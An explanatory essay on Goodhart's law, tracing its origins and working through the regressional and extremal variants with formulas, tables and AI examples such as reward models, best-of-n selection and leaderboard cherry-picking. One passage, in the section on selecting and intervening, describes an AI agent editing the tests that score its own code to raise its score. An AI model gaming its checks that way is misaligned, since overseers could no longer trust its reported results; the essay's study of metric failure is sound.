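# Metric gaming under optimisation pressure, and why designers fix boundaries before mitigations and metrics

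## Goals, metrics and optimisation pressure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number which tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people use it to guide their decisions. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. Economists, teachers, hospital managers and AI researchers now apply it to almost any case where scores rise but what they are meant to measure does not. A school, for example, wants its pupils to learn but cannot observe learning directly, so it looks at exam results, and for a while good results go with learning. If the school then pays its teachers by exam results, the results will probably rise, but it is no longer clear how much learning has risen too.

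Several people arrived at this idea within a few years of each other, and they did not have quite the same thing in mind.

### Where the law comes from

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, was probably the first to describe this problem, in statements that go back to 1969. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a version in which he says that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will corrupt the social processes it was meant to monitor.

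Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes are good. In Chicago, people trusted the census but not the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had almost none. Campbell thought this was because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test score improved, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test.

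In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation adopted targets for the money supply as a more manageable step towards that goal. *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's first-person account of the episode, describes how each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one way of counting the money in the economy) that had so far kept the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the jump in inflation would account for some of that, but the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

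Goodhart proposed his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1990). He said that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The following year, the American economist Robert Lucas offered an analysis now known as the Lucas critique. As *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) puts it, policy makers who have estimated a relationship between two economic variables cannot rely on it to persist once they adopt a policy that exploits it. The essay *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* reproduces Lucas's reasoning that an economic model describes people making the best decisions they can under the current rules, so when the rules change, their decisions change and so does the model. This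 can happen without anyone cheating and without any target. Goodhart thinks his own law contains the core of Lucas's point but is somewhat broader, because officials also want to show that they have met their targets. To do so, they can change their own behaviour or ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the result.

The best-known wording came later, from outside economics. In a 1996 chapter on accountability, Keith Hoskin wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", which Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, quotes as a paraphrase of both Campbell and Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took it up a year later in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities, where she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In her next sentence, she adds that the more people expect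 a good exam result as a matter of course, the less the exam distinguishes one student from another. None of the others had mentioned this effect, which would occur even if every student had honestly learned the material.

The Hoskin and Strathern wording is false if read as a universal law. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* relays a counterexample from the economics writer Noah Smith. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease. Governments then pushed food workers and schoolchildren to wash their hands, and the correlation survived, presumably because handwashing prevents disease. Only some relationships break under pressure, and identifying them requires more precise terms than "measure" and "target".

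### Goal, metric and discrepancy

The goal, G, is what the designer wants. The metric, M, is the quantity the designer can measure and uses in its place; people also call it a proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant set this up by imagining a system that can be in many different states, where each state has some true value G and some measured value M. The person in charge, whom they call the regulator, does not know enough to act on G and so acts on M. The discrepancy, ξ (the Greek letter xi), is whatever separates the two:

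M = G + ξ

This equation is true by definition, since ξ is M minus G. Any conclusions drawn from it depend on what one assumes about ξ. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case, ξ is normally distributed noise unrelated to the goal. In worse cases, it depends on the state of the system or on what somebody has done to raise M.

Subtracting G from M also requires putting both on one scale, which is not always possible, as with height in inches and skill at basketball. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post that the 2018 paper expands, uses percentiles in such cases. A typical member of the top one per cent by the metric will have a lower true value than a typical member of the top one per cent by the goal.

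In AI training, a policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions or outputs. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability to every possible reply to a given message. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good reply, so they collect human judgements, often by showing people two replies and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model scores each reply, and training then adjusts the chatbot's policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. Here G is how good the reply really is and M is the reward model's score. The discrepancy between them arises partly because people misjudge replies and partly because the reward model mispredicts their judgements.

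### Three ways to express optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone selects for, trains for or rewards high values of M. A manager who glances at a sales figure once a year applies little pressure. People commonly measure it in three ways.

One way to measure optimisation pressure is by the fraction of options kept, q, where a smaller q means more pressure. The regulator sets a threshold c and accepts only options that score at least c on the metric M. If one option in a hundred passes, q is 0.01.

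Another method, called "best of n", is to draw n options at random and keep the one with the highest M. Developers use it when they have a model write n answers and return the one with the highest reward model score. On average, the winner ranks above a fraction n/(n + 1) of the population, so the best of 99 ranks above 99 per cent of it.

The third way is to measure how far the resulting policy has moved from the policy it started as. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the new one, then

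KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. For each output one takes the ratio of its new probability to its old one, takes the logarithm, and averages over what the new policy produces. The result is zero if nothing has changed. It becomes large when the new policy often produces things that the old one almost never did.

The first two measures convert into the third. Keeping the top fraction q makes every surviving option 1/q times as likely as before, so the log ratio is log(1/q) for all of them, and that is the KL divergence. For the top one per cent it comes to about 4.6 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best of n, let u be the share of the original population that the winner beats. If there are no ties, u has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

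KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

or about 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Each further step of about 2.3 nats costs ten times as many samples. Training can move a policy a long way without drawing any such list of candidates, which is why KL divergence is the more general measure. It does have a blind spot. Keeping the top fraction or the best of n pushes M up by construction, whereas a policy can drift far from its starting point and score no better than before.

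### Selecting and intervening

A basketball coach who measures a hundred recruits and keeps the tallest ten is selecting, which doesn't change any recruit's height. If the coach hands out thick-soled shoes before measuring, that is intervening, because the shoes increase the measured heights without affecting how anyone plays.

The distinction matters because one kind of failure occurs only when someone intervenes. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of choosing between algorithms by their results on some test inputs. Choosing an algorithm does not change its performance, so the choice cannot break a causal link between test results and real results. The choice can still go wrong, because the winner may have been lucky or the test inputs may not resemble the real ones. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise hold that noise and extreme states cause failures even when one only selects, while causal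 failures require a regulator who acts on the system.

In practice, selection often leads the people being selected to intervene on the metric. If the coach announces the height rule in advance, the recruits can buy the shoes themselves, even though the coach is still only selecting.

AI training falls on both sides of this distinction. Picking the best of n finished replies is pure selection. Training changes the policy, but so long as the reward model scores only finished text, the main effect is to make some replies more common and others rarer, which is close to selection. An AI agent that can edit the tests that score its own code can raise its score without improving the code, like the recruits with the shoes.

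### Gaming, over-optimisation and mismeasurement

A metric can be bad without being gamed, because M may never have been close to G. Manheim mentions nutrition research, where people's reports of what they eat are easy to collect but inaccurate. Respondents could falsify these reports, but people misremember their meals even when the answer has no consequences for them. This mismeasurement makes ξ large before anyone applies pressure.

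Honest over-optimisation needs pressure but no misconduct. Suppose a firm gives a thousand applicants a decent test and hires the top scorer. Even if nobody cheats and the test remains sound, the new employee will probably be somewhat worse than the score suggested, because coming first among a thousand applicants usually takes some luck.

Metric gaming means raising the score in a way that does not serve the goal. The Texarkana contractors did this knowingly, and argued in their defence that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. But gaming does not require bad faith or a broken rule. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces marks for asking questions. The students respond by asking more questions, including some that get in the way of learning. Intent matters when assigning blame, but the metric and the goal can diverge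 without it, so the term also fits AI systems whose intentions, if they have any, are hard to establish.

### Four variants

*Goodhart Taxonomy* sorts the ways a metric can fail under pressure into four, and illustrates each with height and basketball:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high metric also selects for error that happens to be favourable, so a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well as the best player of the day, who stood 6′3″.
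- Extremal Goodhart: selection reaches unusual states where the old relationship no longer holds, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, who needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart: someone intervenes on a metric that merely correlated with the goal, like a person who wants to be taller, sees that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with a different goal exploits the metric, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

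None of these variants is exactly "Goodhart's law". Garrabrant called the adversarial variant the primary mechanism behind the original law, but Manheim and Garrabrant later conceded that their categories do not match what Goodhart and the others first discussed, because nobody had formalised those ideas. The monetary targets show why the match is loose. Banks and the public may well have changed their behaviour in response to the targets, but each central bank had also picked the aggregate with the best past record. The best record among several is usually partly luck, so this selection alone could explain some of the later disappointment. The variants often occur together, as they may have here, and a remedy for one can fail to fix the others.

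A design order is the sequence in which a designer decides what must never happen whatever the score, what will keep the system within those boundaries, and what to measure and reward. Later sections test whether making these decisions in that order, with the metric last, protects against the four variants.

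## Regressional Goodhart: selecting for error

Regressional Goodhart, in which a winning score owes something to luck, is the mildest of the four variants and the easiest to calculate.

### The normal case

We assume that the goal G and the discrepancy ξ are independent and have normal (bell-shaped) distributions with mean zero. We measure everything in units of G's standard deviation, so that G has variance 1, and write ε² for the variance of ξ. The correlation between metric and goal is then 1/√(1 + ε²). El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the same set-up in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* and call ε² the noise-to-signal ratio.

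Now suppose an option scores m. The metric has variance 1 + ε², and its covariance with the goal is 1, because independent error adds nothing to it. For normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is the observed value times the covariance, divided by the variance of the one observed:

E[G | M = m] = m / (1 + ε²)

On average, the score splits between goal and error in proportion to their variances. If ε = 1, the two vary equally, so each accounts for half of the score. A metric like this is fairly good by everyday standards, since it correlates with the goal at 0.71.

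The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. Scores on this metric have a standard deviation of √2, so the top scorer among 100 options averages about 3.55. Its expected goal value is half that, about 1.77. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of options, along with the goal value from choosing on G directly.

| Options | Winner's average score | Winner's expected goal value | Average goal value of the truly best option |
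|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More pressure brings a better winner, but also a larger gap between what the winner scores and what it is worth.

### Why the highest score is still the best choice

The expected goal value is m/(1 + ε²), so the correction shrinks every score m by the same factor and doesn't change their order. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore advises choosing the top scorer if regressional Goodhart is the only problem, though it would be a mistake to plan on receiving 3.55.

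*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, similarly distinguishes choosing a treatment from forecasting its effect. A firm that only wants to launch the better of two treatments cares about their true effects and not about the estimates, so it should be able to choose well using the uncorrected estimates. It needs the corrected estimates if it also has to forecast next year's revenue from the launch.

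The argument assumes that all scores are equally noisy. Suppose one candidate scores 3 on a test with ε² = 3, and another scores 2 on a test with ε² = 0.25. Their expected goal values are 0.75 and 1.6, so the lower scorer is the better choice. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same effect for groups, where a single pass mark on raw scores admits too many people, and worse ones, from the group with noisier scores.

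### Regression to the mean and the two curses

Statisticians and economists knew this effect by other names long before it was named after Goodhart. If the winner above takes a second test of the same kind, its expected score is 1.77, because its luck on the first test does not carry over. This is regression to the mean. People often mistake it for a real decline, or attribute it to whatever they did between the two tests.

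The winner's curse comes from auctions in which several bidders estimate the value of the same thing, and the winner has probably overestimated it. *Decision System Engineering* cites figures from a review of the subject. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some of the predicted profit. This fits the pattern in the table, since the highest of many estimates is more inflated than the highest of a few. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million. The Alaskan case is weaker evidence because it compares the winning bids with rival bids, not with the true value of the leases.

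James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. *Optimizer's curse*, a forum post about the idea, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with a standard error of one. On average, the highest of the three estimates will be 0.85, all of it error. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move further apart, because an option that is clearly better than the rest can come first without being overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, after finding a mistake in their original simulation.

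### Benign Goodhart

Selection also makes the metric worse at telling the selected options apart. With ε = 1, the normal model gives these values:

| Group, by score | Correlation of metric and goal within the group | Average goal value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top tenth | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top hundredth | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top millionth | 0.19 | 3.50 |

Top scorers all have nearly the same score, but their goal values still vary, so the remaining differences in score carry little information about goal value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that for normal distributions the correlation between score and goal value among top scorers goes to zero as selection tightens, but "extremely slowly", as the table suggests. The average goal value of those selected keeps rising.

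Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination benign: the metric stops being informative among the options selected, yet selecting on it still drives the goal towards its maximum. They also drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then for large m

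E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

As stated, this result assumes that the goal varies more than the error (a > b). The worked example has a = b, so it narrowly fails this condition. It is still benign because, with c = 0, the fraction is 1/(1 + ε²), which is positive however large the error.

The condition matters when error is negatively correlated with the goal, so that worse options tend to get more flattering errors. A covariance can't be lower than −√(ab), so if a > b, a + c stays above zero and the goal is bound to rise with the metric. Without the condition, the goal can fall as the metric rises. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and each extra point of score goes with a quarter of a point less of the goal. A test might behave like this if the weakest applicants paid for the most coaching.

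The benign result also relies on the normal distribution's thin tails, and heavy-tailed error can overturn it.

### Correcting the score

One remedy is to shrink each score towards the average of the options. Bayes' rule combines the score with what was known beforehand about options of this kind, and for normal distributions the result is the formula already derived. If the options average μ instead of zero, the corrected estimate is μ + (m − μ)/(1 + ε²), which shrinks scores more when the metric is noisier.

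Shrinkage requires knowing ε² and μ. Companies that run thousands of online experiments can estimate them from past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind tested at Meta, where the experiments that managers chose to launch tended to have inflated effects. The method also adjusts the shrinkage for each experiment, which makes it less sensitive to a wrong assumption about the population. A designer with a new metric and no history has much less evidence for estimating ε² and μ.

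*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests the other remedy, which is to select on one measure and estimate with a second whose errors are independent of the first's. This doesn't require knowing ε². Machine learning researchers do this when they set aside some data for testing.

But the second measure has a cost. Suppose the designer has two equally noisy measures with ε = 1. Selecting on the first and estimating with the second gives an honest figure for a winner worth 1.77. Averaging the two and selecting on the average halves the error variance, and the winner of 100 is then worth about 2.05, though its score will overstate that. So the designer can have a better winner or an unbiased estimate of a slightly worse one. (Shrinking the average would give both, but it needs ε² again.)

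Designers can easily assume that two measures have independent errors, but such measures are also hard to find. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the winner's score on the second measure will average about 2.66 instead of 1.77, so the second measure removes only half of the overstatement. Two reward models trained on the same human judgements would probably have this problem, because both would learn the judges' mistakes.

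### AI leaderboards

Public leaderboards for AI models illustrate regressional Goodhart well because they pick a winner from many noisy scores. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If a company publishes the best of 27 scores, that score will be too high for the reasons above. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

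It is less clear how inflated the scores are. The paper's simulations don't settle the question, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulated spread was arbitrary, and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

In a more useful test, the researchers also submitted two real, identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the difference is just noise, because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes its best score. If those margins are 95 per cent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena's lower figure is compatible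 with this estimate, because more votes mean less noise.

Arena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model. The theory supports this, since the top-scoring variant is the right one to release, but publishing the score used to select it is a problem. Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained on his weblog that this does not address the cherry-picking, since the other variants' scores stay hidden.

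The natural fix is to score the released model on votes cast after it was chosen, and Arena has moved some way towards this. In May 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, said it would mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants at once (LMArena, 2025). By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied a similar label to any model tested anonymously before its release. Companies may still test several variants privately. Nothing in the policy removes the earlier votes from the score, so some of the luck may remain, though later votes would dilute it.

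Variants of one model also tend to get the same questions wrong, so 27 variants give fewer than 27 independent chances. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that they would act like somewhere between 5 and 19 independent variants, depending on how alike they are. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the data did not show that the higher-ranked model was better, even before allowing for private testing. Hidden variants are therefore a secondary worry for most neighbouring ranks.

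The winner's curse would exist even if every company submitted one model and published everything. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for 14 benchmarks by repeatedly redrawing the test tasks at random, re-ranking the models, and checking how far each new winner's score exceeded its original one. By their estimate, the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the correction lowered the leaders' score from 79.2 to 78.3 per cent. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the correction.

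To check their method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and 0.73 after it. Larger benchmarks would also reduce the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks. All these figures concern only the error due to luck in the choice of tasks. ξ also includes any mismatch between the tasks and the work people want done, which resampling the tasks cannot reveal.

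### Whether this is Goodhart's law at all

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, objects that none of this is what Goodhart meant. He was describing a regularity that collapses under pressure. In the basketball example, height is an imperfect guide to ability, but if taller players are better on average even among the very tall, selecting for height doesn't make it a worse guide. The reply would reserve Goodhart's name for failures beyond the error that comes with any imperfect correlation.

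The normal model mostly supports this. The factor 1/(1 + ε²) is the same at every score, so no amount of selection changes the relationship between metric and goal. The post includes the caveat that the correlation falls among top scorers, but this happens only because their scores lie so close together. In Goodhart's account of monetary aggregates, by contrast, the relationships themselves broke down.

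In the paper Manheim cited in the comments, he and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because it "cannot be avoided", since any inexact metric will diverge from the goal in the tail. On this view, it belongs in the family because it occurs whenever someone optimises a metric that differs from the goal, whatever else goes wrong.

That is slightly too strong. A metric that is always two points too high differs from the goal but picks the same winner. A score already shrunk by Bayes' rule also differs from the goal, but on average it does not overstate the winner. Shrinking cannot recover the shortfall, though. In the example with 100 options, the designer still gets 1.77 when 2.51 was available, and only a more accurate metric would close that gap.

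If the top-scoring option falls short of its score by about as much as we would expect from noise, the shortfall is not evidence that anyone gamed the metric or that the metric has broken.

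## Extremal Goodhart: when the old relation stops holding

In the normal model, the expected goal value is a fixed fraction of the score, so a designer can measure that fraction once and rely on it at any score. Extremal Goodhart covers cases where this fails because, far above the ordinary range, a higher score brings no more of the goal, or even less.

### A model too simple, and a change of regime

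Manheim and Garrabrant split extremal failures into two forms. In the first, model insufficiency, the metric rests on a simplified relation that causes no problems within the observed range. Their example is a machine learning system that fits a low-degree polynomial, such as a straight line, because the higher-order terms are small in the data.

Suppose the goal depends on some quantity s as G = s − s²/20, and in every past case s was between 0 and 2. The best straight line over that range is roughly 0.9s + 0.03, which is off by at most 0.04 there. If someone then uses the line as a metric and selects for high scores, s will rise beyond that range and the line will become badly wrong. The goal reaches its maximum of 5 at s = 10, where the line predicts about 9. By s = 20, the goal has fallen to zero while the line predicts about 18.

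The human taste for sugar, an example from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, is probably a case of extremal Goodhart. Sugar was scarce when the taste evolved, and people who ate more of it tended to be better nourished. People now eat far more sugar than their ancestors could find, which makes them less healthy.

The other form is a change of regime, where the relation differs from one region to another. Manheim and Garrabrant write the simplest case as G = M + x for scores up to some threshold a, and G = M + y above it. If y is smaller than x, the goal drops as the score passes a. The measuring instrument can cause such a change. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the damage at its top readings will be worse than past readings suggest. The process that generates the values can also change. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground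 than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest layer of air. Robert Wadlow also seems to be an example, because his height came from a pituitary disorder, which isn't why most tall people are tall.

More data can help with the first form, because the s²/20 term is present between 0 and 2 and precise enough measurements would reveal it. But even a designer who knew the relation below a perfectly couldn't infer y from it. A designer who has seen only ordinary cases often can't tell which of the two problems they will face.

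### A correlation cut off by a boundary

*Goodhart Taxonomy* also gives an abstract example. The metric M and the goal G follow a correlated normal distribution, but only points inside a large disc are possible, so M² + G² must stay below some limit. The disc might represent a physical limit on how extreme an option can be overall. Most points lie well inside it, and anyone looking at them sees only the correlation. But the highest possible metric score is at the point on the disc's edge where the goal value is zero.

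With a correlation of 0.8, a radius of 3 removes less than 3 per cent of the original distribution. The table shows what happens for these values as the score rises.

| Score | Options scoring at least this | Expected goal value at this score | The same without the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 7 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1 in 85 | 1.44 | 1.60 |
| 2.5 | 1 in 1,800 | 1.28 | 2.00 |
| 2.8 | 1 in 90,000 | 0.85 | 2.24 |
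| 2.9 | 1 in a million | 0.58 | 2.32 |

A designer who picks the highest-scoring of a hundred options does well, but picking the highest-scoring of a million achieves less of the goal than settling for a score of 1. This is because options near the maximum score of 3 can't have a high goal value. With still more samples, the winner's score approaches 3 and its goal value approaches zero.

The fall can happen without a continuous boundary. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a chatbot with three possible outputs. It gives a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) another 49 per cent, and a poor one (0.4) the remaining 2 per cent. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. The poor answer scores highest because it has an irrelevant feature that raises its score.

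This reward model would look good in an ordinary check, since its scores correlate with quality at 0.88. Average quality is 0.74 without selection and 0.84 for the best of five answers. It falls to 0.47 for the best of 100, because a sample that large probably includes the poor answer at least once, and the model scores it highest. With 19 or more draws, the designer would do better to take the first answer.

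### Heavy-tailed error

In both examples, someone added the bad extreme by hand. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the goal can also fall when the error is independent of the goal and has the same distribution everywhere, provided that distribution has a heavy tail. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a normal one.

Their main case is an error that follows a power law. Its density is proportional to x^(−β) above some minimum η, so that

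P(ξ ≥ x) = (η/x)^(β−1)

and doubling x always divides the probability by the same factor. We take β to be greater than 3, because otherwise the variance is infinite and the correlation between metric and goal is undefined.

What matters is how far an error tends to overshoot once it has passed x. For normal errors, the expected overshoot shrinks as x grows. For exponential errors, it stays the same. For power-law errors, it grows in proportion to x:

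E[ξ | ξ ≥ x] = x + x/(β − 2)

Now suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1, and the designer accepts only scores of at least m, where m is well above 1. An option with goal value g needs an error of at least m − g to pass, so its expected score, given that it passes, is

m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

which is lower for better options. With β = 3.5 and m = 3, the worthless options that pass average a score of 5, and the best options that pass average 4.33. The worthless ones needed a bigger error to get in, and power-law errors that have to be big tend to be much bigger than necessary.

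If the designer then raises the bar from 3 to 6, about 18 per cent of the worthless options that had passed will still pass, but only 10 per cent of the best ones will. The average goal value of the remaining options therefore falls.

The next table compares power-law error (β = 3.5) with exponential error. The goal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each error has half the goal's standard deviation, so each metric has a correlation of 0.89 with the goal.

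| Options kept | Average goal value, exponential error | Average goal value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top tenth | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top hundredth | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Top thousandth | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top ten-thousandth | 0.86 | 0.55 |

(A goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formulas for this case appear to set it to 1, so the table uses corrected constants. The shape of the curves does not change.)

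A designer could not foresee this from the correlation, which is the same for both metrics. At moderate selection, the power-law metric is even slightly better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that a correlation between metric and goal is not a strong argument that maximising the metric is safe, and the table supports this conclusion.

But although all the designer's effort may be wasted, the result is on average no worse than picking at random. For large m, the average goal value is about 1/2 + (β − 1)/(12m), so it falls back towards 1/2, the average with no selection, but stays above it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the same question, points out that selection can't push the average below its unselected level if the error is independent of the goal value. For an error of a given size, the options that pass are those whose goal value exceeds some level, and their average can't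 be lower than the average of all options.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general versions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, again for independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, strong enough selection returns the expected goal value to its average. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as with normal error, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value also grows without limit. Exponential error falls just between the two conditions, which fits the flat column in the table.

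El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider a goal that follows a power law. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, extreme scores come mostly from extreme goal values, and the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers approaches 1. A venture capital fund might be in this position if the best companies are worth thousands of times more than the average one, whereas a school choosing pupils by a test probably isn't.

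El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between metric and goal. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.9 would mean keeping at least about the top 48 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

This rule is best treated as a heuristic. In the example above, following it would mean keeping the top half, whose average goal value is 0.74, but the top tenth averages 0.90 and even the top hundredth does better than the top half. In one of the paper's own cases, where goal and error both follow power laws, the rule gives a limit of one option in 256, but the harm begins only at around one in four million. With normally distributed error, there is no limit. A more accurate metric can usually withstand more selection, as the rule implies, but the accuracy of the rule's limits depends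 on the tails of the distributions, which cannot be determined from the correlation.

### Error that depends on the goal

All these results assume that error is independent of the goal, which is doubtful. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of people rating research plans, where more complicated plans are likely to have larger effects and be harder to judge, so the errors grow with the stakes. Dependence can also help, because some very good work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check.

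El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error depends on the goal value, and the expected goal value falls without limit as the score rises. Goal values can be arbitrarily low, and worse options have errors with slightly heavier tails, with the tail exponent going from 5 for the best options towards 4 for the worst. The error has zero mean and the same variance at every goal value, so a designer who checked both would find nothing wrong. The expected goal value still falls because, at extreme scores, even a slightly heavier tail outweighs the rarity of terrible options.

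The loss grows very slowly, though, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the score, so raising the score from a hundred to a hundred million only about doubles the loss. The result rules out any general guarantee based only on the mean and variance of the error, but it gives little reason to expect an unlimited loss in practice.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop independence in another way. Their goal is never negative, and options with a goal value near zero tend to get the largest errors. Taken over all options, the error still follows a power law, with exponent b. For large m, they find

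E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1)

so the goal goes to zero, which is its worst possible value. A larger b means a lighter tail and also a faster fall, whereas with independent error a lighter tail does less harm.

This result depends partly on measuring pressure by the threshold m. The fraction of options that score above m is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so under tight selection the average goal value of the options kept roughly equals the fraction kept, whatever b is. A designer who keeps a fixed, very small fraction would therefore lose about as much with a light power-law tail as with a heavy one.

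The two papers also use "weak" and "strong" in different senses, which is confusing because they share an author. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation among top scorers. Goodhart's law is weak if that correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative. For Majka and El-Mhamdi, the law is weak if the expected goal value stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if it goes to its minimum. Several cases therefore change their names from one paper to the other:

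| Case | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Normal goal and normal error | Weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Strong | Weak |
| Goal falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, takes this work to suggest that the outcome depends mainly on the relative thickness of the two tails, while noting that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi's example makes that doubtful. When the goal is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the goal falls back to its average if the two are independent, but to its minimum in their example, where the two are dependent. The tails are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the dependence.

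### The recommender simulation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system to see whether a heavy-tailed discrepancy might arise without anyone choosing the distribution. Each item of content is a number, and the simulated user has a fixed taste of 0.2. The user's preference at any moment is a weighted average of that taste and everything the algorithm has shown so far. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the algorithm moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. The algorithms differ only in step size.

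The metric and the goal both add up the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, but they are based on different models of the user. The user's own taste weighs as much as 50 past items in the metric's model but only 5 in the goal's, where content therefore sways the user much more easily. The designer has underestimated how addictive the content is.

Across 100,000 randomly drawn step sizes, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The step size that did best on the goal scored 56,539 on it. The one that did best on the metric scored 61,099 on the metric but only 986 on the goal, less than 2 per cent of the best goal score.

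Much of this result may come from how the simulation scores satisfaction. Each round adds 1/(δ + d²), where d is the gap between the item and what the user wants, and δ is 0.00001. An exact match in a single round would add 100,000, more than the best algorithm earned in all 100 rounds. The totals probably depend on a few near-exact matches, which even a small change in the user would spoil. A smoother measure of satisfaction might show a much smaller loss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive but not compelling.

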